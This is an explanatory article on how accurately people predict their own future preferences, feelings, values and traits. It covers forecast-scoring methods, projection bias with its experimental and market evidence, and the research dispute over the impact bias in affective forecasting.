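# How accurately people predict their own future preferences and values

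## What people predict about themselves and how accuracy is scored

A self-forecast is a person's prediction of what they will later want, feel, do or value. People make self-forecasts whenever they decide on behalf of a later self, such as when they marry, take out a mortgage, choose a profession or write down which medical treatments they would refuse. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, the organisation theorist James March (1978) divided rational choice into two guesses about an uncertain future, one about consequences and one about preferences. Research on self-forecasts concerns the guess about preferences and has since expanded to include feelings, conduct and character.

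Suppose a hospital on a remote island offers a thirty-year-old nurse a ten-year contract. It will pay off her student debt, but she must repay the money if she leaves early. To decide, she needs to know about the island, including the rents, the ferry and whether the hospital will stay open. She also has to predict what she will want, such as whether she will prefer the island to the city at thirty-seven, and how she will feel during the third winter. She has to predict what she will do, such as whether she will save the extra pay as she intends. Finally, she has to predict what kind of person she will be, including whether adventure will still matter more to her than living near her parents and whether she will still make friends easily. In *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) note that good decisions about getting married, going back to university and buying a car also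 require good predictions of one's own feelings.

### Preferences, feelings, values and traits

In everyday speech these words run together. The research keeps them apart, because a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

A preference is a comparison that someone makes from their own point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its basic form as an agent preferring X to Y. A person's preferences can change even if their tastes don't. One reason is that a preference can reverse when only one of the two things compared changes. The nurse may like the island as much at thirty-seven as she did at thirty and yet prefer the city, because her sister has moved there. Another reason is that preferences over things depend on what the things are for. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends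 on whether they mean to keep warm or build a shelter.

Values are broader than preferences. Shalom Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose list of ten values is the most widely used, describes them as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance. His list includes security, benevolence, stimulation and self-direction. In this theory, a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant to the situation, so people can mispredict their preferences even if their values stay the same. Suppose the nurse's father falls ill and she now wants to go home. Her preference has reversed, but the order of her values may not have changed. She may always have ranked benevolence above stimulation, but nothing on the island had brought the two into conflict until her father fell ill.

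A personality trait is a relatively stable pattern in how someone behaves, thinks and feels. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, explain that traits describe what people are like, whereas values motivate them. A creative person does creative things, but someone who values creativity may think it important and want to be creative without ever acting on it. The nurse could therefore predict correctly that she will still value friendship, but predict wrongly that she will still be sociable.

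Feelings are the pleasure or distress of particular moments, and what a person wants may not reflect them at all. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. It uses "predicted utility" for a belief about experienced utility, which makes a person's forecast of their own feelings a predicted utility. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia has two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them again. If someone asked him on Monday which toaster he would want on Tuesday, he could correctly answer "either", and his only mistake would be about how it would feel to make toast on Tuesday.

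People's behavior can differ from what they want, value and feel. The nurse may correctly predict that she will want to save a fifth of her pay, value thrift and feel better for saving, but she may still spend that money by the end of each month.

The four kinds of forecast are still related. People mostly want what they enjoy, and Loewenstein and Schkade call predicting preferences and predicting feelings closely related tasks. But how far an error in one kind carries over to another has to be tested. An experiment on predicting feelings about an event does not by itself show whether people know what they will value in ten years.

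### Four ways to score a forecast

*Forecast verification*, a guide by an international group of weather scientists called the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, sets out the standard scores for weather forecasts. These scores apply equally well to people's predictions about themselves. All the scores used here except correlation start from the error, which is the forecast minus the outcome.

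Average error, or bias, is the mean of those errors with their signs kept, and average absolute error is the mean with the signs dropped. In an invented example of how far the two can differ, four nurses sign the island contract. Each rates their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefers the city) to 10 (strongly prefers the island), with 5 meaning no preference, and forecasts the rating they will give in ten years.

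| | Today | Forecast | Ten years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Dan | 7 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The average error is zero, even though all four people were wrong. The average absolute error is 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, which is enough to put Ben on the wrong side of the midpoint. A hospital planning for the group could therefore rely on the average forecast, but Ben's own forecast would seriously mislead him.

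The same cancelling affects any measure of how much people change. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, define predicted change as the forecast minus today's answer and actual change as the later answer minus today's. They compute each in two ways. Directional change keeps the sign, so rises and falls across people can cancel out, while absolute change keeps only the size. In the table, predicted and actual directional change both average zero, so the group looks well calibrated, but predicted absolute change averages 0.5 and actual absolute change averages 3, so the same people seem to have badly underestimated how much they would change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, compare this to the elevators in a skyscraper, whose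 average height hardly varies while each one goes up and down all day. Much of the dispute over the end-of-history illusion, the expectation that one will change less in future than one has changed in the past or will actually change, depends on which of the two measures a researcher uses.

Measuring absolute change can also mislead, because it ignores direction. If Anna had forecast a fall from 5 to 1 and then risen from 5 to 9, she would have predicted the amount of change exactly but missed the outcome by eight points. A single-number forecast can also hide the change a person expects. If Carla thinks her current rating of 5 is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her most sensible single forecast is 5, even though she fully expects to change. A researcher would be wrong to interpret that forecast as a belief that she will stay the same.

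Another score, correlation across people, measures whether those who forecast higher numbers than others also end up with higher numbers. In the table the correlation is about −0.3, so people who forecast a stronger taste for the island tended slightly towards liking it less than the others did. Now suppose the same four people also forecast how homesick they will be in their first month, from 0 to 10.

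| | Today | Forecast | First month | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Ben | 1 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Carla | 1 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Dan | 1 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 4 | +3 |

Everyone overestimates by three points, so the forecasts are heavily biased. They still rank the four people perfectly, and the correlation is 1, because adding the same amount to every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged. Whether the forecasts are good depends on what they are used for. The psychologist Samuel Gosling gives a practical case in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*. A clinic whose clients tend to overestimate how upset a positive HIV test will leave them can still use their forecasts to find out who will take the news worst, and prepare those people. The island hospital could likewise use its forecasts to look after Anna first.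 But knowing that she will be more homesick than Dan doesn't help Anna decide whether to sign. She needs to know how homesick she will be, and her forecast is three points too high.

The remaining score is skill: how much better a forecast does than some simple baseline. It exists because some things are easy to predict, and a low error may reflect an easy task. *Forecast verification* names two usual baselines in meteorology, the long-term average and persistence, the assumption that nothing will change. For a person, the persistence baseline is the forecast that their later answer will equal their present one. With absolute error as the measure, the formula is

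skill = 1 − (average absolute error of the forecast ÷ average absolute error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the first table, persistence misses by 4, 4, 2 and 2 points, an average of 3, against 2.5 for the nurses' own forecasts. Their skill score is 1 − 2.5/3, or about 0.17, so their forecasts were slightly more accurate than repeating today's answers would have been. With only four people, this figure means almost nothing, and according to the guide, skill scores are unstable in small samples. In the homesickness table, persistence misses by 5, 4, 2 and 1, which also averages 3, the same as the nurses' own error, so their skill score is 0. Their forecasts ranked everyone perfectly but predicted the level of homesickness no better than assuming that moving to the island would make no difference.

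Persistence, the forecast that nothing will change, is a hard baseline to beat for anything stable, and values and traits are fairly stable by definition. A high correlation between forecasts and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that people can foresee how they will change. If some people are much more sociable than others and remain so, their forecasts will correlate strongly with the outcome even if each of them just repeats today's answer.

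### When nobody has changed and the answers differ

All these scores treat the later answer as the truth. In weather forecasting, according to *Forecast verification*, people can usually ignore errors in the observations if they are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. With questionnaires, it is often doubtful that the errors are that small. Someone who rates the importance of security at 6 one week may rate it at 7 the next because they slept badly, read the question differently, or couldn't decide between the two numbers.

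Test-retest reliability is how closely a measure's results repeat when people take it twice before any real change is likely. The gap between the two sittings has to be long enough for people to forget their previous answers but too short for them to change. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a paper on a personality questionnaire, recommends about two weeks, because over many months or years the correlation alone cannot separate unreliability from true change.

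*We need to talk about reliability* gives a formula for the standard error of measurement, which estimates the noise in a person's score. It multiplies the standard deviation (the spread of scores in the sample) by the square root of one minus the reliability. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error is then 2 × √0.25, or 1 point. The gap between two answers is noisier than either answer because both contain error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of repeated pairs from unchanged people will lie within 2.77 points of each other, so a move from 6 to 8 doesn't prove that someone changed. The average gap for an unchanged person is about 1.1 points.

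Noise of 1.1 points can make accurate predictions look wrong when researchers compare absolute changes. Suppose a thousand people correctly predict that they will not change at all. When they answer again ten years later, noise moves their answers by 1.1 points on average, and a researcher who compares absolute changes concludes that they underestimated how much they would change. Their predicted changes contain little matching noise, because people usually give today's answer and their prediction in the same sitting. A passing mood tends to push both numbers the same way, so it largely drops out of the difference between them. Directional change avoids the problem because upward and downward noise cancel across people. One remedy for absolute change is to also measure how much answers differ over two weeks and count only the change beyond that amount.

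Some errors do not average out, however many people take part. Loewenstein and Schkade illustrate several with expectant parents who forecast their happiness on a scale from 0 to 100. Parenthood may bring such highs and lows that it changes what "extremely happy" means to them, so a 70 after the birth may not mean the same as a 70 before it. Forecasting can also alter the result. A parent who predicted unbroken joy may be more disappointed because of the prediction, or may simply repeat it later to save effort. Loewenstein and Schkade prefer a design in which only half the participants make a forecast and everyone later reports how they feel. Comparing the two halves shows whether forecasting changed the reports, but it does not correct for changes in how people use the scale.

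### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

*Forecast verification* uses the meteorologist Allan Murphy's terms to distinguish a forecast's quality, which is how closely it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly, but it may still give a public forecaster the information they need.

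People can make the right choice even when their self-forecasts are wrong. A nurse might expect her contentment to be 8 out of 10 in a job on an island and 5 in the city, and so choose the island. If her contentment there turns out to be 6, her forecast was wrong by two points, but her choice was still right if the city would have given her a 5. A forecasting error leads to the wrong choice only when it is large enough to reverse the order of the options. She could also forecast the island perfectly and still choose badly because she was wrong about the city. Nobody would observe that error, since she did not go there. Researchers can score a forecast against what happened, but to score a choice they must also estimate what would have happened otherwise. Some studies use regret as a measure of bad choices, which relies on the person's own guess about that.

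People can also be wrong about the consequences of a choice. If the hospital closes in the fourth year, the nurse may regret signing even though everything she predicted about herself was accurate. Her choice can also turn out badly even if it was reasonable given what she knew at thirty.

Judging a choice to be wrong requires a standard that forecast accuracy does not supply. Kahneman and colleagues apply experienced utility only where a separate value judgment has identified it as the relevant criterion. The nurse may have signed because the island had no other nurse. If she expected to be happy there and was not, she misjudged her feelings but may still have done what she had most reason to do.

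## Projecting present tastes onto the future

Suppose the nurse visits the island on a bright day in July before she signs. She knows she will like it less in the dark of January, but she may underestimate how much less. Projection bias is the tendency to predict that future tastes will be closer to present ones than they turn out to be. The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin modeled this idea mathematically in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far.

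### The model

The model starts from a utility function, u(c, s), which gives the value a person gets from consuming c while in state s. Consumption is meant broadly and can include owning a coat or living with an illness. The state is whatever alters the person's tastes, such as hunger, cold, addiction or the standard of living they are used to. Someone now in state s′ who wants to know what c will be worth to her in state s should arrive at u(c, s). Instead she arrives at

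(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

Her prediction is a weighted average of what c will be worth to her in the future and what it would be worth in her present state, with α as the weight on the present. When α is 0, she predicts correctly. When α is 1, she expects to have exactly the tastes she has now. For values in between, she adjusts her forecast in the right direction but not far enough.

Suppose a shopper values a winter coat at 60 in typical weather and at 100 on an unusually cold day like today. If the weight she puts on today's value, α, is 0.4, she predicts that the coat will be worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100, or 76, to her in typical weather. She buys it for 70. When the weather returns to normal, the coat is worth only 60 to her, so she returns it for a refund. With an α of 0.2, she would still overvalue the coat, at 68, but she would correctly decide not to buy it. At this price, her bias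 leads to a wrong choice only if α is above 0.25.

The error can also make people underestimate how much they will want something. In an example from economist Frank Schilbach's 2020 lecture *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias*, a burger is worth $5 to a person when she is hungry and $1 when she is full. With an α of 3/4, she predicts after lunch that a burger will be worth only $2 to her that evening, when she will be hungry. She would refuse to order one in advance for $3, although she would gladly pay that by evening.

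An α of 1 gives the same prediction as the persistence baseline. For any lower α, the person's error is α times the baseline's error, so her skill score is 1 − α, or 0.6 for the shopper with the coat.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that a person correctly foresees her future state and misjudges only how it will affect her tastes. She knows she will be hungry at five o'clock, but not how much she will want to eat. She is unaware of this error but otherwise plans rationally. The simple version of the model uses a single α, the strength of the bias, for everything, so a person is as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining cocaine addiction, and a hungry person is as bad at imagining fullness as a full person is at imagining hunger. Loewenstein and colleagues consider this too restrictive for a general definition. The model also doesn't explain how tastes change, so a researcher has to specify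 that before using it to predict people's mistakes.

### Habits and saving

Loewenstein and colleagues apply the model to a person who has a fixed sum to spend over her life and who gets used to whatever she spends. She enjoys only the amount by which her spending exceeds what she is used to. If she spends more when young, she later enjoys any given level of spending less and wants additional spending more. Her best plan is to start low and keep raising her spending. If she has projection bias, she underestimates both effects and plans to spend too much too early. The proof holds for any degree of projection bias (any α above zero), unless she starts out with an expensive habit that she would do best to break.

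She may then fail to keep even to that plan. In an invented example, a person lives for three periods, with 180 to spend, no interest on savings and an α of 0.4. She starts out used to spending nothing, then in each later period is used to exactly what she spent in the previous one. Her enjoyment in each period is the logarithm of the amount by which her spending exceeds what she is used to.

| | Youth | Middle age | Old age |
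|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Her plan when young | 26 | 53 | 101 |
| What she spends | 26 | 56 | 98 |

By middle age she is used to spending 26, and she wants more than she expected. Extra spending has become more valuable to her in both remaining periods, but the increase is greater for middle age, when her spending will be closer to what she is used to. She therefore spends 3 in middle age that she had planned to spend in old age. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that this happens over three periods for the utility functions economists usually assume, and conjecture that it also happens over longer lives. They suggest, more tentatively, that such a person may also work more or retire later than she had planned, because money has become worth more to her.

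In a 2002 working version of the paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin show which errors make people break their plans. Suppose a student starts smoking and intends to quit when she graduates. If she underestimates only the damage to her health, she will be worse off than she expected but will still quit on schedule. But if she underestimates how much she will want the next cigarette, her plan will fail.

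The evidence on habits fits the model but doesn't establish it. In a survey that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 15% of high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day predicted they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Heavy smokers, who already knew what addiction felt like, also underestimated how likely they were to keep smoking. Of these, 68% expected to be smoking, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack a day. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the occasional smokers' error may therefore be overconfidence about self-control.

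Many households also save less than they intend. Projection bias could explain this, but so could present bias, the extra weight people give to the present. Both imply that people save less than planned while their wealth is rising. When wealth is falling, projection bias implies that people save more than planned, whereas present bias implies that they still save less.

Another difficulty is that household data on food spending show no sign of habits. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that people who have habits but fail to foresee them will spend much as if they had none. That may be right, but then researchers can't use this kind of data to distinguish strong projection bias from an absence of habits.

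### Buying things that last

A coat, a tent or a car is useful to its owner for many days, and how much she wants it varies from day to day. Suppose it will last D days, its average daily value is m, and today it seems worth m₁ a day. Its true value is Dm, but a shopper with projection bias perceives Dm + αD(m₁ − m), where α is the strength of the bias. She therefore overvalues it on days when she wants it more than average and undervalues it on days when she wants it less. If she has only one chance to buy, she may buy something she shouldn't or pass up something she should buy.

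Repeated chances to buy shift errors towards buying too much. At a price of 70 and an α of 0.4, the shopper in the earlier example will buy the coat on any day when it seems worth at least 85 to her. If one day in ten is that cold, she has an 88% chance of meeting at least one such day in twenty independent visits. If she can't easily return the coat, a single visit on such a day is enough to leave her with one she shouldn't own, but she would miss a coat she should own only if it seemed overpriced on every visit. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that sellers profit from exciting customers and then letting them pay quickly, which is one argument for cooling-off periods.

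They also argue that projection bias explains impulsive purchases of durable goods better than present bias does. Someone who overweights the present will eat too many potato chips, because the pleasure is immediate. But most of a tent's benefit comes later, so the same person has little reason to buy one.

### Hunger, mugs and craving

The best-known experiment is Read and van Leeuwen (1998), *Predicting Hunger*. They approached employees of Amsterdam firms, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and offered them a free snack for delivery a week later. The employees could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack such as a chocolate bar or crisps. At each time of day, the researchers told half the people that the snack would come after lunch and the other half that it would come in the late afternoon, which made four groups, each with 50 people in the analysis. The table shows the share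 of each group who chose an unhealthy snack, as reported by Loewenstein and colleagues.

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Both groups took their future hunger into account, choosing unhealthy snacks more often for an afternoon when they would be hungry than for the hour after lunch. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it had no bearing on what they would want in a week. Averaged over the two delivery times, present hunger raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 19 percentage points.

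The table also gives a rough estimate of α if we assume that people whose hunger would be the same next week chose correctly, and treat the percentages as utilities. The percentage for hungry people choosing for a full future was 16 points too high out of a possible 52, which gives an α of about 0.31. The percentage for full people choosing for a hungry future was 22 points too low, which gives 0.42. With 50 people in each group, either estimate could be close to zero or well over a half. Read and van Leeuwen's head counts also differ from two of the percentages by about two points.

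A larger problem appeared the following week, when the researchers returned and let everyone choose again. Based on their counts of who switched, about 90% of the hungry people and 76% of the full people now took an unhealthy snack. Among those who had been hungry when choosing for a time when they would be full, 42% had picked an unhealthy snack in advance, and 82% now took one. Projection bias predicts the opposite error, that they would order too many unhealthy snacks in advance. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to present bias. To keep it out of their measure of projection, they compare advance choices only with other advance choices. This is sensible, but it means the estimates of α depend on treating some advance choices as true preferences. Some people who asked for an apple may have been stating a good intention rather than predicting what they would want.

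Time of day is also an imperfect stand-in for hunger, because people are more tired at five o'clock than at one. In another experiment, described in the first draft of Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's paper (2000), researchers changed hunger directly by asking some supermarket shoppers to eat a muffin before they went in. Items that weren't on the shopping list made up 34% of these shoppers' purchases, against 51% for shoppers who hadn't eaten one. This avoids the problem of tiredness, but the hungrier shoppers may have bought some of the extra food to eat straight away, which would involve no forecast.

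Experiments with coffee mugs come closer to measuring forecasts directly. People tend to value an object more once they own it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. In the lecture *Projection Bias*, the economist Benjamin Bushong (2025) reports an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler with 27 students at Carnegie Mellon and 39 at Pittsburgh. Half of them saw a mug and predicted what price they would sell it for once they owned it. Those students then received the mug and named a real selling price.

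| | Predicted price | Actual price | Actual price, no forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $3.73 | $5.40 | $6.46 |
| Pittsburgh | $3.27 | $4.56 | $4.98 |

Students at both universities underestimated how attached they would become. Students who made no forecast (last column) set higher prices, so making a forecast may have lowered the others' prices. If so, the first two columns understate the error. The forecasters had no incentive to predict accurately, but Loewenstein and colleagues report the same error in a second study, where the price people named in advance was binding if they won a mug on a coin toss.

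In a related experiment with 43 Cornell students, sellers asked $6.37 on average for a mug and buyers offered $1.85. Sellers guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39. The same rough arithmetic as before gives an α of 0.46 for the sellers and 0.44 for the buyers. But the students were predicting each other's prices, so these figures apply to self-forecasts only if the students made their guesses by imagining themselves in the other role.

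Craving produces a similar pattern. Schilbach describes a study in which 13 people recovering from heroin addiction said what they would pay for an extra dose of the substitute drug buprenorphine in a week. The median was $60 when they were asked two hours before their regular dose and $35 just after it. The amounts are very uncertain with so few people, but all of them had taken an extra dose before and knew what they were buying.

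### Coats and convertibles

Laboratory studies involve small stakes and an experimenter who is watching. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, instead studied real catalog orders for cold-weather items. If people project their present tastes onto the future, customers who order a coat on a very cold day should overvalue it and be more likely to return it. The study found that a 30°F drop in temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95%, so about 104 items came back for every 100 that would have come back otherwise.

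This small effect doesn't imply that α is small, because most people who order a coat in a cold spell would have wanted it in any weather. The bias changes the decision only for those who were nearly indifferent about buying, and some of them will keep a coat they regret because returning it is a nuisance.

Schilbach reports that Busse and co-authors (2015) tested whether unusual weather for the time of year affected a purchase as expensive as a car. People bought more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather. They were also more likely to return a convertible bought in good weather or a four-wheel drive bought in bad weather. The same mistake should lead house buyers to overvalue a swimming pool on a hot day, but this is harder to test because someone who buys in early summer may also get to use the pool sooner, which is a reasonable thing to pay for.

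### Other explanations

Learning about the product probably doesn't explain why the weather affects what people buy. A test drive in the snow can show buyers what four-wheel drive does, but buyers who had learned something useful should be more satisfied and return fewer purchases. The studies of coats and cars both found more returns. Learning is also an unlikely explanation of the snack results, since office workers already know what an apple and a chocolate bar taste like.

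Mood could also explain the convertible sales, because people may spend more freely when the sun is out, but it doesn't explain why four-wheel drives sold better in bad weather. A general change in mood should push sales of both in the same direction.

Salience is harder to rule out. If cold weather merely reminds people that they need a coat, they have no special reason to return it later, so the catalog returns are evidence against this explanation. But the cold might also make buyers give more weight to warmth and less to price or style, and they would then have second thoughts once it passed, as projection bias predicts. The mug experiment is stronger evidence against salience, because the students had the mug in front of them when they made their forecasts and still predicted too low a price. Owning the mug may still have drawn their attention to its good points, but then salience would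 have changed their tastes and they would still have failed to foresee the change.

Buyers may also be mispredicting the weather rather than their own tastes. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket orders at an outdoor cinema, note that some economists explain such behavior by extrapolation, meaning that buyers expect future conditions to resemble today's. A customer who orders a coat because she expects a hard winter, and returns it when the winter turns out mild, may have predicted her own tastes perfectly. Researchers can't tell from returns which error a buyer made, which hardly matters for a theory of shopping but does matter for the study of self-forecasts. The small experiments are more informative on this point than the large markets because the researchers told people when the snack would come or that the mug would be theirs, so participants had much less to mispredict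 besides their own wants.

Experience doesn't seem to correct the error. People have been hungry thousands of times and still misjudge how hunger will affect their choices. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made offers for an object over five rounds, learning after each whether they had bid too low or too high for the owner. The first bids were too low because the bidders underestimated how attached owners become. Bids rose towards the most profitable level over the five rounds, but started too low again when the experimenters introduced a different object of similar value.

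## Forecasting how future events will feel

When the nurse asks herself how she will feel during her third winter on the island, she is making what psychologists call an affective forecast, a prediction of how she will feel after an event and for how long. People usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) allow that people may judge the strength of a feeling fairly well, but argue that they overestimate how long it will last. Psychologists now use a broader term, impact bias, for overestimating either how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Researchers disagree about how bad people's forecasts are, partly because that term is so broad.

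### Where a forecast goes wrong

Gilbert and colleagues argue that people tend to adjust too little for the passage of time when they predict their feelings. Someone predicting how she would feel a week after losing her job imagines the loss, feels some of the dread now, and then adjusts for the week that will have passed. Feelings are usually strongest at the start, so if she adjusts too little, her forecast will be too extreme. Projection bias is a similar error, in which the forecast stays too close to the person's present tastes rather than to the first reaction.

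People may also imagine a different event from the one that happens. "Going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly from a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire, and the two may feel very different afterwards. People also sometimes make forecasts to motivate themselves. A student who tells herself that failing algebra will ruin her life may be trying to make herself study.

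Two other causes have received most of the attention. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define focalism as the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event and to underestimate how much other things will affect one's feelings. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a mother who, when imagining how she would feel seven years after her youngest child's death, thinks about the death but not about her other child's school play or a new project at work, which would also affect her feelings. In an experiment by Wilson and co-authors (2000), college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Asking fans to consider what else would be on their minds reduced but did not remove the error.

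The other cause is immune neglect. People are good at coping with bad news by reinterpreting it. They find reasons why they never wanted a job they didn't get, or decide that the person who left them was wrong for them all along. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system. It works best when people don't notice it, since an excuse gives little comfort once they recognize it as one. People therefore fail to allow for it when they predict how they will feel. Immune neglect should exaggerate only forecasts about bad events, whereas focalism should exaggerate forecasts about good ones too.

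### Breakups, tenure and housing

Gilbert and colleagues tested these ideas in six studies with more than a thousand people. In one, students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and students whose relationship had ended at least two months earlier reported how happy they were. In another, assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. Former assistant professors who already knew their tenure decision reported how happy they were. All the ratings were on a seven-point scale.

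| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two months or more after a breakup | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| First five years after winning tenure | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| First five years after being refused tenure | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points, but the actual difference was about 0.5. Their forecasts for the following five years were much closer to the reported figures, so they knew they would recover but underestimated how quickly.

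These two studies compare forecasts by some people with reports by others, and the two groups may differ. Students still with their partners may have better relationships than the ones that ended, and so more to lose, in which case their gloomy forecasts might be right. A third study avoided this problem by following the same Texas voters through the 1994 election for governor. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had expected to be less happy a month after a defeat, but they were about as happy as before.

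To separate immune neglect from the other causes, the researchers had students apply for a job and then rejected them. For some applicants a single interviewer made the decision, and for others a panel had to agree unanimously. One person's opinion is easier to dismiss than a unanimous verdict, and ten minutes later the students rejected by one interviewer felt better than those rejected by a panel. Students who only predicted their reactions expected to feel equally bad in both cases. They had not allowed for how much easier it would be to explain away a single interviewer's rejection.

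Focalism seems to explain the result of the best-known study of housing, *Location, Location, Location* by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003). A lottery assigns Harvard students to the houses where they will live for the rest of their degree. Before the draw, students expected to be much happier in a house they considered desirable than in an undesirable one. A year later, the two groups were about equally happy. The students had focused on differences between the houses, such as location and architecture, and given too little weight to things that would be much the same in any house, such as living with friends. Because the assignment was random, students in the desirable houses were not naturally happier than the others.

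### Which feeling did they predict?

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel in general some time later. After the event, they ask people how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election takes it to mean "how will you feel about the loss?", so her prediction and her later report answer different questions.

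In a hypothetical example, a student fails to win a scholarship. Two weeks later, she feels 4 points worse than usual whenever she thinks about it, but she thinks about it for only a tenth of her waking hours and feels normal the rest of the time, so her average mood is 0.4 points below normal. If she had predicted "4 points worse" because she thought the question was about those unhappy moments, her prediction would have been right for those moments but would have seemed wrong by 3.6 points. If she had understood the question but expected to think about the scholarship half the time, she would have predicted 2 points worse, a real error called focalism. A researcher who has only her forecast and her later mood can't tell whether she misunderstood the question or overestimated how often she would think about the scholarship.

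People's feelings about an event can differ from their feelings in general. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries for several days a few months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again a few months after. Their daily reports were no different afterwards, yet they said they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry about the attacks.

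To test their argument, Levine and colleagues surveyed students in California, Texas and Washington, DC three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it. The analysis covered 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. Half predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. After the election, the researchers again divided each half at random between the two questions. Students who predicted and then reported their feelings about the result were accurate on average. Those who predicted and then reported their feelings in general overestimated how much the result would affect them. The pattern was the same in a study of exam grades, and students overestimated less when the researchers clarified the general question. In separate studies, most participants took the general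 question to be about the event.

The students' accurate predictions about the election may not show much insight into their future feelings. A student who dislikes McCain in October will probably still dislike him in November, and her answer to "how happy do you feel about the result?" may mostly express that opinion. If so, she could predict her answer well without knowing much about how she would feel. The researchers told participants that they meant the emotion they were feeling at that moment, but this may not have kept opinions out of the answers.

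Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013), mainly criticizing the 2012 paper's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) write in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert accused them of leaving out unfavorable studies, misclassifying others and including experiments designed to weaken the bias. The table compares the two sides' estimates for studies that asked about feelings towards the event itself. The numbers are overestimates in standard deviations, so 0 means no average bias.

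| When researchers asked about feelings towards the event | Original estimate | Wilson and Gilbert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |
| After a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Each row is based on about seven studies, so a few decisions about classification can change the result. For example, in a study where people rated their feelings about the price of something they had bought, Wilson and Gilbert counted the price as bad news for every buyer, while Levine and colleagues objected that some buyers were pleased with what they had paid. Even the original estimate shows some overestimation after a delay, so neither set of numbers supports a simple claim that people predict their feelings about events accurately. But when Levine and colleagues removed the experiments designed to weaken the bias, the overestimate was still significantly larger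 for general feelings after a delay than for the other kinds of question. They acknowledge that the meta-analysis can't show whether misunderstanding or focalism causes the difference.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as "immediately". In one of the 1998 experiments, people read a newspaper story about a child's death, answered questions such as how well written it was, and then reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay, because the readers must still have been thinking about the child. Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 90 people in each group. One group read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story, while the others read the story itself. The ratings used a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning worse feelings.

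| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 4.92 |
| Reported immediately after reading | 4.33 |
| Reported after the questions about the writing | 3.41 |
| Reported after a two-minute neutral video | 2.93 |

Levine and colleagues conclude that people predicted their immediate reaction well and that even a short distraction makes them look biased. The first conclusion is a little generous, because the 0.59-point difference between the forecast and the immediate report was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons, but not after. The drop over the next few minutes is much clearer, but it can support either side. A bad feeling that fades after two minutes of neutral video is the kind of thing Gilbert and Wilson say people fail to foresee.

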